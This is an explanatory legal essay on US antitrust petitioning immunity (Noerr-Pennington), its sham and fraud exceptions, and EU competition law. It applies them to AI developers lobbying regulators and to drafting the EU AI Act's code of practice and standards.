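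The court had not said how many filings make a series, and that became the main issue for Judge Milan Smith in *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand* (2024). Relevant Group was developing hotels in Hollywood. The owner of the nearby Hollywood Athletic Club challenged four projects in which Relevant had or allegedly had an interest, arguing that the city had not properly studied their environmental effects. According to Reason's *The First Amendment Right To 'Greenmail' Developers*, the owner dropped lawsuits against two of the projects after Relevant agreed to pay $5.5 million. When Relevant's lawyer later asked Stephen Nourmand, who ran the company that owned the club, to drop another lawsuit, Nourmand allegedly answered, "It's going to take a check to make this go away."

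Relevant sued under the federal racketeering statute, to which the Ninth Circuit applies the same immunity as in antitrust cases. Relevant counted 20 proceedings by including comment letters, objections and administrative appeals. Smith counted four, one for each project. He agreed with the trial judge that four is much closer to two than to 29. The Ninth Circuit had already held that two was too few. He thought that counting letters and motions would leave lower courts with no clear way to draw a line.

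The two-step test therefore applied, and Relevant failed at the first step. A state court had found violations of the environmental law in one of the projects. The settlement of two others required changes to noise and building height that someone worried about the environment might really want. The law also generally sets a low threshold for success, because it is meant to make officials consider environmental harm before they approve something. Because the challenges were not baseless, the court did not consider the remark about the cheque.

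Relevant fairly argued that counting lawsuits is a crude way to detect abuse. Four lawsuits that each stall a hotel may do more damage than 29 small ones. Other courts have been less demanding. In *Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets* (2015), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let a case go forward over four challenges to a planned supermarket.

The Supreme Court has not taken up this question either. In another hotel case, the Ninth Circuit (2025) held that unions in San Diego were immune when they lobbied the mayor and city council against a redevelopment. It let part of the case continue because some of the alleged conduct might be a sham, according to OnLabor (2025). The hotel company's *Petition and Appendix* (2025) argued that the Ninth Circuit's refusal to apply the test for serial filings conflicted with decisions of three other appeals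 courts. On 14 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Petition In Suit Challenging Unions' Antidevelopment 'Playbook'* (2025).

### Lying to a legislature and lying to a judge

None of these tests depends on whether the company told the truth. In *Omni*, Scalia repeated Black's holding in *Noerr* that deception in a political campaign does not matter under the Sherman Act. But the Court warned in *California Motor Transport* that lies told in an adjudication are different. In 1993 Thomas expressly left open whether, and how far, a litigant's fraud can lead to antitrust liability.

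There are decent reasons to treat the two settings differently. Legislators expect lobbyists to exaggerate, and they can hear from the other side. To punish false claims in politics, a court would also have to work out which votes the claims had changed, and the Ninth Circuit refused to make that kind of inquiry in *Sessions*. Judges and licensing officials have less freedom, because they must apply fixed standards to evidence often supplied by the parties and usually have to give reasons. A false document can do more damage in their proceedings, and the damage is easier to show afterwards.

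An agency that writes general rules is the difficult case. When it sets a fuel standard for a whole state, it acts much like a legislature, but it may depend on technical data that only one company has, which makes it as easy to deceive as a court.

### Unocal's patents and California's petrol

The FTC brought a case about this situation in 2003, against the oil company Unocal. In 1990 and 1991, while the California Air Resources Board was writing a rule for cleaner petrol, Unocal gave it research on how the composition of petrol affects exhaust emissions. The FTC alleged that Unocal had described the research as "nonproprietary" and had not mentioned that it was seeking a patent based on the results.

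The regulator adopted its rule in November 1991, and refiners spent heavily to change their plants. Unocal announced its patent in 1995, too late for refiners to switch cheaply to something else. In 1997 a jury awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each gallon of infringing petrol made by several large refiners. The FTC estimated that Unocal's patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year.

An administrative law judge at the FTC dismissed the complaint in November 2003, mainly because he considered the writing of the fuel rule a legislative process in which *Noerr* protected even false statements. The Commission reinstated the case in July 2004. It thought the label "legislative" was not enough to decide the matter, so it examined how much discretion the regulator had, whether the regulator expected truthful information, and how far it had to rely on Unocal for the facts. In the Commission's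 view, a company could lose immunity outside openly political settings if its lie was deliberate, could be checked against facts, and was central to the outcome.

No court reviewed that reasoning. Chevron agreed to buy Unocal in 2005 and settled with the FTC by promising not to enforce the patents. The Commission's opinion shows how the agency might approach a similar case, but it does not bind a federal judge.

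The FTC did not have to attack the fuel rule itself, as most plaintiffs would, because the harm it wanted to stop came from royalties that Unocal chose to collect. An AI developer could create the same problem by persuading an agency to require a particular method of marking AI-generated images, describing the method as free to use, and later demanding payment under an undisclosed patent. If the developer's lie instead led to a rule too strict for a rival to meet, the rival would have a much harder case, because the government's decision would be the direct cause of the harm.

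### Merck's mumps vaccine

That harder case reached the Third Circuit in 2024, in *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation*. Merck was the only licensed maker of mumps vaccine in the United States from 1967 to 2022. In the late 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that doses might become too weak towards the end of their 24-month shelf life. At the FDA's suggestion, Merck put more virus into each dose. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, had to accept the plaintiffs' version of disputed facts at that stage of the case. In that version, the extra virus did not solve the problem, and Merck did not tell the FDA.

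Doctors who bought Merck's mumps vaccine sued the company, alleging that it ran a flawed trial and used the results to persuade the FDA to let it keep its label claims about shelf life and the share of patients who developed antibodies. Merck's alleged motive was to keep out GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which sold a mumps vaccine in Europe and wanted to bring it to the United States. GSK would have to show that its vaccine was no worse than Merck's, and that standard would be easier to meet if Merck reduced the claims on its label. The doctors said that Merck's conduct had kept GSK out for more than a decade and kept prices high. Merck denies wrongdoing and defends its submissions as legitimate, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Declines to Revive Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Case Against Merck* (2025). Nobody in the antitrust case claimed that the vaccine was unsafe or ineffective.

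The trial judge let the antitrust claim proceed, but the Third Circuit reversed 2–1. Judge Montgomery-Reeves found "troubling evidence" of misrepresentation but held that Merck was immune. Merck's submissions were petitions, even if the FDA had required some of them, because Merck used them to try to persuade officials to approve the label. They also weren't a sham. Under the Third Circuit's earlier decisions, a judge ignores the false statements and asks whether the petition would have had merit without them. Even a petition that fails this test is a sham only if the company meant to do harm through the process itself. The doctors had conceded that the process did not injure them, and Merck had wanted the FDA's approval, which it got.

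She also thought the FDA's decision, not Merck's private conduct, had delayed GSK. When the FDA later learned of the potency problem and the alleged flaws in the trial, it neither recalled the vaccine nor asked Merck to change the label. This is the best part of her opinion, because when an agency learns that a company misled it and leaves its decision in place, it is hard to say that the truth would have changed that decision. But the FDA might have decided differently if it had known from the start, and GSK might then have entered the market years earlier.

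Judge Patty Shwartz dissented. She would have recognised a separate exception for a company that knowingly makes a false statement in an adjudication and thereby changes its result. To identify an adjudication, she borrowed five considerations from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin:

- the general nature of the agency's authority
- how formally it finds facts
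- how far politics can influence its fact-finding
- whether anyone testifies under oath or penalty of perjury
- whether it has broad discretion or must follow definite standards that a court can review

She concluded that the FDA had acted much like a court, because unelected experts examined evidence about one company and considered whether to penalise it. False statements to them were a crime, and a judge could have reviewed the penalties they threatened. The considerations favoured the defendant in *Mercatus Group v. Lake Forest Hospital* (2011), where a hospital had opposed a competing medical centre before a village board. The Seventh Circuit treated the board's proceedings as legislative, so the hospital kept its immunity despite its alleged misrepresentations.

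Shwartz also argued that the label itself did marketplace harm, which the immunity does not cover. Merck kept printing the label after learning that it might be wrong, and Shwartz thought a jury could find that GSK paused its work before the FDA had ruled on anything, partly because it could not match the published claims. The majority answered that GSK had to match the claims only because the FDA had approved them. An AI developer that publishes inflated safety scores would have more trouble using that answer, since no US agency approves the scores and a rival may lose customers simply because its honest figures look worse.

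Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that several other appeals courts seem to recognise an exception for fraud. Shwartz counted eight that have recognised or at least suggested one:

| Federal appeals court | Does a company lose immunity for a knowing, material lie in an adjudication? |
|---|---|
| First, Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Yes, under a separate exception |
| Sixth Circuit | Yes, because the court treats the lie as a kind of sham |
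| Seventh Circuit | Yes, though its decisions explain this in both ways |
| District of Columbia Circuit | Probably, judging by a decision about claims other than antitrust |
| Fourth Circuit | Undecided, but any exception would cover only serious fraud |
| Third Circuit | No, as the majority read its earlier decisions |

For the state AI laws, this means a company that lies in an adjudication is more exposed in California (Ninth Circuit) and Illinois (Seventh Circuit) than in Pennsylvania. Shwartz's list does not include the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The listed courts that accept the exception must all distinguish adjudication from lawmaking, and Shwartz called it uncontroversial that a lie told in a legislative proceeding stays immune.

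Law360's *In re: Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* reports that the full Third Circuit refused to reconsider the case in February 2025, over the objection of three judges. Gupta Wessler's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), filed for the doctors, then asked the Supreme Court whether deceiving the government in an adjudication is completely immune "so long as the deception succeeds". Two groups that favour stronger antitrust enforcement supported the doctors. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) stressed that the panel's reasoning would protect even intentionally false labelling, and the Open Markets Institute argued that material lies to regulators should have no immunity.

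The Supreme Court denied the petition, No. 25-45, on 20 October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chatom Primary Care, P.C., v. Merck & Co., Inc* (2025). A denial does not mean that the Court agrees with the decision below. This case also had an obvious defect, because the doctors had told the Third Circuit that they were not relying on a separate fraud exception, and the majority held that they had given up the argument. Merck called the case "an exceptionally poor vehicle" for review (Morse, *Merck Says Vaccine Case 'Poor Vehicle' For Antitrust Review*, 2025). The Third Circuit also marked its opinion non-precedential, although the earlier decisions it relied on do bind later panels. A plaintiff who raises the fraud exception from the start, probably in another circuit, would give the Supreme Court a better case.

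The doctors' question exposes a weakness in the Third Circuit's position. If success proves that a petition was genuine, and fraud has no separate exception, the most convincing liars get the most protection. Broadening the sham exception would be a poor remedy, because *Omni* limits it to people who do not want the outcome they ask for. A separate exception for fraud in adjudications fits the Supreme Court's decisions better, and requiring proof that the lie changed the result would protect companies from lawsuits over minor errors.

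### False alarms, false tests and serial complaints

Suppose an AI executive tells a state senate committee that small developers' models will soon let amateurs build biological weapons, although his company's own tests suggest otherwise. Because the committee is considering a general bill, the testimony is immune from antitrust claims in every circuit, even if he exaggerated deliberately to burden competitors. Prosecutors may be able to charge him if he lied under oath, but a prosecution would not give the small developers treble damages. Immunity depends on whom he was trying to persuade. *Noerr* does not protect the same false claim when his sales staff make it to hospitals choosing between his model and a rival's.

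False test results sent to an agency are harder to classify. A state agency might, for example, be setting a minimum for how many dangerous requests a model must refuse. A large developer reports that its model refuses 99%, although its internal logs show 85%. The agency has no other data and sets the minimum at 95%. A smaller developer whose model refuses 90% has to delay its release. The large developer's model also fails the rule, but that developer may be able to withstand the delay. Similarly, Merck allegedly preferred claims that neither it nor GSK could meet.

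A court using the Seventh Circuit's five considerations would probably find that the agency was making law, especially if the agency invited public comments and had wide discretion over the number. The large developer would then keep its immunity. It could lose that immunity under the FTC's reasoning in the Unocal case, because the false figure was deliberate, easy to check against the logs and central to the rule. The result could also change if the agency were deciding whether to approve one company's model. Outside the Third Circuit, the large developer would then risk losing immunity if it submitted false results about that model under penalty of perjury and the agency had to apply a fixed standard.

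The smaller developer would still have to show that the lie changed the agency's decision. A record stating that the agency chose 95% because one company had achieved 99% would help greatly. If the agency learned the truth and kept the minimum anyway, the claim would probably fail for the reason Montgomery-Reeves gave. The plaintiff would also need evidence that the company knew its figure was false, not just that it made an honest mistake. Tests of AI models can give different results depending on the prompts and the grader, so a lower figure from another laboratory would not be enough by itself.

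A false report about a rival's safety incident could be a sham, a fraud or neither. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of serious incidents from the public as well as from developers, so a competitor could presumably file one. Suppose a developer reports that a rival's model helped attack a power station, knowing that no attack took place, and only wants the investigation to tie up the rival's engineers and worry its customers. The rival could argue that this meets both parts of the sham test, because the developer is using the investigation itself to harm a competitor and no reasonable person would expect an honest investigation to confirm the report.

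If the developer really hopes that the Attorney General will win a penalty against the rival, the sham argument is much weaker, even though the lie is the same. The rival would then need the fraud exception, which requires showing that the lie affected an adjudication. A court that imposed a penalty because of forged logs would clearly be adjudicating, but an office that merely receives reports is not, and a prosecutor has wide discretion over whether to investigate. The rival should therefore find out what the developer wanted, whether it knew the report was false, and whether the loss came from the investigation or from a later decision. If customers left because the developer sent them a copy of the report, the rival can challenge that separately, as Omni could challenge the rumours about its business.

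Repeated complaints raise the same problem as the Hollywood hotels case. A large developer could oppose every data centre that a competitor tries to build in California, using the same environmental law as Nourmand's company. If it challenged three projects, the Ninth Circuit would probably apply the two-step test to each challenge, and one plausible argument about water or noise might protect each one. If it challenged 25 and lost 24, the competitor could argue that the developer had a policy of filing without regard to merit. Internal instructions to oppose every project before anyone had read the plans would be powerful evidence of that policy. Winning half the cases would probably defeat the competitor's claim, as it did for the unions' 29 actions.

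A competitor alleging sham lobbying should count separate proceedings, not letters, and focus on those where officials had to follow definite standards. Even many speeches by a developer to a city council about whether data centres are good for the town are ordinary politics.

Even without immunity, a developer that acted alone in lying or filing can be liable only under section 2 of the Sherman Act, so the plaintiff would have to show that the developer had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. Merck was the only supplier of its vaccine for 55 years, but an AI developer with several strong competitors could tell a regulator a serious lie about one of them without coming close to a monopoly.

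## Does the immunity cover lobbying over EU rules?

A US court would probably give an AI developer immunity for lobbying in Brussels, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question and lower courts have disagreed. That immunity would not protect the developer in Europe. EU competition law has no general equivalent of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and it can punish a dominant company for misleading a public authority even if the deception works.

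The question matters because most of the largest American developers took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and then signed it. The code is voluntary and shows developers how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

### Canadian vanadium and Libyan oil

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to this issue in *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962) but did not settle it. Continental Ore sold vanadium, a metal used to harden steel, and shipped some to a Canadian customer every month from March through December 1942. Canada then made a Union Carbide subsidiary its exclusive wartime buyer, and Continental lost the business. Continental complained to the Canadian official in charge of metals, who referred it to one of the companies it was complaining about. Continental offered to prove that the subsidiary took its orders from Union Carbide,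 and that Union Carbide and another producer had divided up Continental's Canadian sales.

The lower courts treated all this as a matter for the Canadian government. Justice White disagreed and sent the case back for a new trial. He called *Noerr* "plainly inapposite" because the companies had engaged in private commercial activity and had not asked Canada for any law. He did not say whether *Noerr* would have protected them if they had.

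In 1971 a federal trial court in California declined to extend the immunity to lobbying of foreign governments. Occidental Petroleum had bought the right to drill for oil off the coast of a Gulf sheikhdom, and it accused Buttes Gas & Oil of persuading a neighbouring sheikhdom and Iran to claim the same waters. The judge thought the constitutional right to petition had little or no application to foreign governments, and he found the alleged persuasion "a far cry from the political process with which Noerr was concerned". He still dismissed the case under the act of state doctrine, which stops US courts from ruling on the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on that ground alone in *Occidental Petroleum Corporation v. Buttes Gas & Oil Company* (1972), so it did not rule on the trial judge's view of *Noerr*.

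The leading decision in favour of immunity is the Fifth Circuit's *Coastal States Marketing, Inc. v. Hunt* (1983). Libya had nationalised an oilfield belonging to BP and to Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brothers. Hunt sent hundreds of oil users a notice that the oil still belonged to him and BP, and the brothers joined 21 lawsuits BP had filed in various countries. Coastal States, which was buying the oil from Libya, claimed that the notices and lawsuits were a boycott and had frightened off its customers and bankers. It argued that the First Amendment does not protect lawsuits in foreign courts.

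Judge Alvin Rubin answered that *Noerr* interprets the Sherman Act, which does not treat petitioning a government as a violation. He saw no reason why conduct lawful at home should become evidence of illegality in a US court because it took place abroad. He also did not think the protection should depend on the political character of the foreign government. He extended the protection to the warnings to customers, because people who sue in good faith normally give notice first.

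Rubin found some support in *Continental Ore*. He reasoned that if the immunity stopped at the border, the Supreme Court could have said so instead of distinguishing *Noerr* on its facts. This inference is weak, because a court has no need to decide a hard question when an easier one settles the case.

Later courts have tended to follow Rubin. The antitrust lawyer Asciolla wrote in *Recent Cases on Antitrust Implications of Petitioning Foreign Governments* that several trial courts had done so by 2011, but none had explained the basis for the immunity. One of them protected Apple's requests for injunctions in Germany and Taiwan against a maker of music players. Asciolla advised companies not to take much comfort from this trend.

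He also describes a case in which airlines had jointly sought foreign governments' approval for a fuel surcharge. The court held that filing rates collectively was not petitioning, and its reasons did not depend on the governments being foreign. A developer that files a safety document with an EU office because the rules require it may face the same objection.

### Does it matter where the immunity comes from?

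The immunity may well not cover lobbying abroad if it comes only from the First Amendment, but there is no obvious reason to exclude such lobbying if the immunity comes from the Sherman Act, as Rubin held.

Even the statutory reading leaves some doubt. One of Justice Black's reasons for it in *Noerr* was that companies lobbying together leave the decision to the government, which is as true in Brussels as in Pennsylvania. But he also relied on the needs of representative government, and it is harder to argue that American democracy suffers if Google risks antitrust liability by writing to the European Commission. The judge in *Occidental* made a similar point about the Gulf states.

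Lobbying in Brussels would still have a stronger claim to immunity than lobbying in the Gulf did in 1971, because the EU has an elected parliament, publishes drafts and invites foreign companies to comment on them. Rubin's reading also seems closer to Black's opinion, which relied mainly on the statute. A developer sued in Texas, where Fifth Circuit precedent binds federal trial courts, could rely on the immunity with more confidence than one sued in a circuit that has not settled the question.

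The federal enforcement agencies have long agreed with Rubin. In their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC promised not to challenge "genuine efforts to obtain or influence action by foreign government entities". In their example, a mining company asks a foreign ministry to close a competitor's mine on safety grounds, which would give the company an effective monopoly in the United States. The agencies would take no action, even though the ministry's investigation temporarily shuts the mine. They would presumably treat a developer the same way if it asked EU officials to investigate a rival's model.

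This promise does not cover shams or other conduct that *Noerr* would not protect in the United States, and the agencies cited *Allied Tube* as an example of the latter. It also describes only how the two agencies will use their discretion, so a rival or a group of customers can still sue, and a judge can still follow *Occidental*.

### When US law applies at all

A developer needs immunity only if US antitrust law applies to its conduct. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 excludes much foreign commerce from that law but leaves imports into the United States under the ordinary rules. For other foreign trade, the plaintiff must show a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports or on an American exporter's business. That effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim.

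Suppose a large American developer persuades the EU to adopt a testing rule that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. A French start-up that sells only in Europe would have no US claim for its lost European sales, so the developer would not need the immunity. A Boston start-up that sells to European hospitals might have a claim, because the Act covers harm to American exporters, and the developer would then need the immunity. The developer would also need it if the French start-up had abandoned a plan to sell in the United States because of the developer's actions.

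American customers could also be affected if several developers privately agreed to release only models that met the EU rule, even in countries where it did not apply. Those customers might get a weaker product or wait longer for it. US law would plainly apply to that agreement, and the immunity for lobbying Brussels would not cover it, for the same reason that lobbying immunity did not cover the lawyers' boycott in *Trial Lawyers*.

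### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not explain in detail how they should do this.

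Article 56 fills the gap with codes of practice, which the AI Office, part of the European Commission, must encourage and facilitate. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft the codes, and academics, civil society groups and other companies may support the drafting.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Around a thousand participants joined the process, which began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, took written comments on each, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

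Developers had more access than most participants, because they attended separate workshops with the chairs as well as commenting on the drafts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. Some changes to the text eased the burden on developers. The third draft, for instance, removed large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess. But the developers had no vote, and the chairs decided what to write.

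Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the code's first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the voluntary code, but it must still comply with the Act. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can therefore cite the code, while other companies must show compliance another way and can expect more questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments under a code into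 account when setting a fine.

Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. Only a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request, can do that. The Act as adopted in 2024 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act. The Commission's August 2025 decision found the code adequate but did not give it general validity.

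### How much of the code did the developers already do?

The safety chapter keeps the basic design of the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. A signatory defines levels of dangerous capability, tests its models against them and decides in advance what safeguards each level requires. The main additions give outsiders information and some influence, which the early frameworks mostly left to the company's discretion.

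| | Early company frameworks | The code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chosen by the company | Four compulsory ones (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation), plus any others the company identifies |
| Level at which a risk is unacceptable | Set by the company | Set by the company, which must justify it |
| Outside evaluators | Mostly optional | Required, with exceptions |
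| First report of a serious incident | No regulatory deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the framework | The public, in whatever form the company chose to publish | The AI Office, in full |

The second row matters most for competition. Like California's SB 53, the code lets each developer set its own danger threshold. A small company with a powerful model may have to pay for outside evaluators, but it does not have to adopt a threshold that OpenAI or Google wrote. Companies that already had a framework still had less to change, which gave them a commercial reason to prefer this design to a stricter or different one.

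### Applying the US test to the code

The developers had an economic interest in the code, but they do not seem to have exercised decision-making authority in a private association, which is the other main part of the *Allied Tube* test. The Commission appointed the chairs who drafted the code, and the Commission and member states assessed it. A developer's comments on a draft look much more like a letter to a regulator than like the steel companies' votes in that case.

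A plaintiff could object that the chairs were private experts, not officials. In *Continental Ore*, a private company did not count as the government merely because Canada had appointed it to buy vanadium. But that company was a subsidiary of an alleged conspirator, and no official had approved what it did. The chairs had no models to sell, and public bodies reviewed their text before it had any official effect. The objection would be stronger if the review had been a formality, as Judge Pfaelzer found in the fire-code case, or if evidence showed that a developer had secretly written a passage and a chair had inserted it without reading it.

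Petitioning immunity does not obviously cover signing the code, because a company that signs, unlike one that lobbies, is not asking the government for anything. Signing is also not an agreement with a competitor if each company makes its commitments separately to the Commission. The companies should be careful in the task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. If they used its meetings to agree on one danger threshold, or to agree to stop supplying businesses that also used a non-signatory's models, they would be making a private agreement alongside a public process.

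The case is harder if American hospitals refuse to buy from a company that has not signed the code. No law requires the refusal, so the company's loss is marketplace harm. But the developers did not write the code, and a hospital that relies on it is following a text that public officials endorsed. The company would need to find something else the developers had done together, such as a joint campaign telling hospitals that non-signatories were unsafe.

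### The committees that write the standards

The European standards bodies look much more like the fire association. CEN and CENELEC are private non-profit associations whose members are the national standards bodies of some 34 countries. At the Commission's request, their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies' employees do much of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

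Under an EU regulation in force since 2023, only representatives of the national standards bodies, not those employees, can formally adopt a standard the Commission has requested. Lawmakers wanted to limit the power of large companies, which could vote directly at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

This rule helps developers under *Allied Tube*, but perhaps not enough. National standards bodies are often also private associations, and they usually form their positions in committees that include companies. An engineer from a large developer might help write a requirement in JTC 21 and then vote in a national committee on whether to support it. A US court could find that the company had exercised decision-making authority at both stages, even though a national delegate cast the final vote. The court would find this harder to conclude if the company had been only one of fifty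 members of one country's committee.

The developers' other argument is that these bodies have official authority, which the fire association lacked. EU legislation names them, and the Commission asks them to write the standards. Companies that follow a finished standard are presumed to comply with the legislation only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law, although a private body wrote it.

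A US court might therefore treat losses caused by the presumption as government-caused harm. That argument would not cover losses caused by a buyer in Chicago who insists on the standard because it is popular, or who adopts a draft before the Commission has accepted it. Even after publication, a company may prove compliance by other means, so a customer who refuses any other proof is making its own choice. If competitors had rigged the standard to exclude a rival's method, the rival's best claim in a US court would concern losses caused by these customers' choices.

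### What EU competition law protects

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements, and Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Neither mentions lobbying, and an ordinary joint request for legislation is unlikely to infringe them because it restricts nothing until lawmakers act. Competition law was not a serious obstacle when more than 40 European companies asked the Commission in July 2025 to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. But the EU courts have not created a general immunity, and have instead ruled on particular kinds of dealings with public authorities one at a time. Agreements on standards have no blanket exemption either, though the Commission's 2023 guidelines treat them as normally harmless if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access to the standard is fair.

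Lawsuits get the strongest protection. In *ITT Promedia v Commission* (1998), a publisher of telephone directories complained that Belgacom, Belgium's dominant telephone company, had abused its position by suing it. The Commission rejected the complaint. Under its test, a lawsuit is an abuse only if the dominant company could not reasonably regard it as an attempt to establish its rights, so that it could serve only to harass the other side, and if it is part of a plan to eliminate competition. The EU's General Court upheld the rejection, stressing that access to the courts is a fundamental right and that a lawsuit can therefore be an abuse only in wholly exceptional circumstances.

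These conditions closely resemble the two-step test that the U.S. Supreme Court adopted five years earlier for sham lawsuits. A developer that challenged a rival's patent in Munich on a plausible theory would probably be safe under either test.

Companies that mislead public authorities have much less protection. The drug company AstraZeneca gave several patent offices misleading information about when its ulcer medicine Losec had first received a marketing authorisation. The date determined whether it could get extra patent protection. The Commission fined the company €60 million in 2005. The General Court reduced the fine to €52.5 million, and the Court of Justice upheld the finding of abuse in 2012. The Commission only had to show that the misleading statements were likely to win the company exclusive rights it was not entitled to and so keep cheaper versions off the market, not that every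 patent office had been misled.

In *AstraZeneca*, the company's success with the patent offices made the harm worse. The Third Circuit took nearly the opposite approach to Merck's mumps vaccine, where the approval Merck obtained helped to show that its petition was genuine. The General Court did consider how much discretion the authorities had and whether they had to check what they were told, much as American judges do when they distinguish adjudication from lawmaking. Because patent offices have little discretion over a date, the decision is a less certain guide to how a court would treat a false claim made while officials are drafting a general rule.

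*AstraZeneca* applies only to dominant companies, but EU courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50%, which is lower than most US courts require for monopoly power. A developer with a smaller share can still face fines under the AI Act if it gives the Commission misleading information when asked for documents about a model.

Competitors who mislead officials together can break EU competition law even if none of them is dominant. In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined Roche and Novartis more than €180 million for an arrangement to exaggerate the dangers of using Avastin, a cancer drug, to treat eye disease. Many doctors used it as a cheap substitute for Novartis's eye drug Lucentis. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an agreement to give misleading safety information to the European Medicines Agency, doctors and the public could restrict competition by its purpose,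 so the authority did not have to prove the agreement's effects.

AI developers should probably worry more about this case than about *AstraZeneca*. Suppose two of them agree to tell the AI Office, and their customers, that a cheaper open-weight model helps people build weapons, although their own tests show it does not. In the United States, their statements to an office writing general rules would very likely be immune. In the EU, the agreement itself might be illegal. The Court objected to misleading information, so its objection does not extend to an honest joint warning about real test results.

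### When the state requires the conduct

EU law also protects companies that had no choice. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that Articles 101 and 102 cover only what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible for anticompetitive conduct if a law requires it or leaves no room for competition, but they are responsible if the law leaves them some room to compete.

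Lobbying can create this defence. Belgian tobacco companies ran a cartel that forced shops to sell cigarettes at the price printed on the tax label, but supermarkets kept finding ways to give discounts. While parliament was debating a new tax code, a member who was also secretary of the tobacco wholesalers' association proposed an amendment making the printed price compulsory, and it passed. When a supermarket chain complained, the Commission at first declined to apply the cartel rules because the state now required what the cartel had wanted.

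Official encouragement does not exempt an agreement from EU competition law. In 2001, during the crisis over mad cow disease, French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum beef prices after pressure from the agriculture minister. The Commission fined them, though it reduced the fines because of the minister's role. AI developers could not defend a pact to delay their models by arguing that the EU required it, because the code of practice is voluntary and even Article 55 lets them choose their own safeguards.

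The defence would be available to a company that received a binding order. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it ordered one developer to withdraw a model from Europe, that developer could hardly be liable for obeying. But if two rivals then agreed to withdraw their models too, they would be acting voluntarily.

The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC apply a similar but narrower rule. Under their 2017 guidelines, foreign compulsion is a defence only if refusal would bring severe penalties and the company can carry out the order entirely within the foreign government's territory. The developer that received the order from Brussels could therefore use this defence for withdrawing the model in Europe, but not for also agreeing with its rivals to withdraw the model in the United States.

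## Should lobbying for rules that hurt rivals be immune at all?

Critics of petitioning immunity object that it protects lies, bribes and abuse of official procedures. Some add that the best-organised companies can get laws that mainly serve themselves. Few critics, however, want to punish a company for honestly asking for a law that would hurt its competitors.

### The case for overruling *Noerr*

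In *Antitrust and Corruption* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that the Supreme Court misread the Sherman Act in 1961, when Justice Black reasoned that the Act regulates business, not politics. Wu says the lawmakers who wrote the antitrust laws between 1890 and 1914 were worried about monopolies' political power. Critics of the time accused Standard Oil and the New Haven railroad of bribing officials to hold back competitors. A 1907 federal report found that Standard Oil used its influence to block laws that would have let rival pipelines take the land they needed. That report is better evidence about the 1914 laws than about the 1890 Act, but Wu finds similar concerns in the earlier debates.

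Wu also asks what would have happened if the railroads had deceived a private body instead of a legislature. A court would probably have applied the rule of reason, as the courts did in *Allied Tube*. He sees nothing in the statute that justifies automatic immunity just because the target was a government.

Wu argues that Justice Black created the immunity to avoid a difficult constitutional question, and that later judges extended it to conduct the Constitution does not protect. He blames *Omni* most. In 2001 a federal court in Louisiana relied on it to hold that a riverboat company would keep its immunity even if it had bribed officials to deny competitors a licence. In 2013 another court protected an asphalt company whose rival accused it of lying to local governments about their own regulations. Even Robert Bork, whose *The Antitrust Paradox* generally argued for less antitrust enforcement,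 thought *Noerr* went too far.

Wu wants the Supreme Court or Congress to abolish the immunity and leave companies with only the First Amendment as a defense. A judge would first decide whether the conduct violated an antitrust statute. If it did, the judge would ask whether it was speech or petitioning and, if so, whether the government's interest in preventing corruption outweighed the company's First Amendment right.

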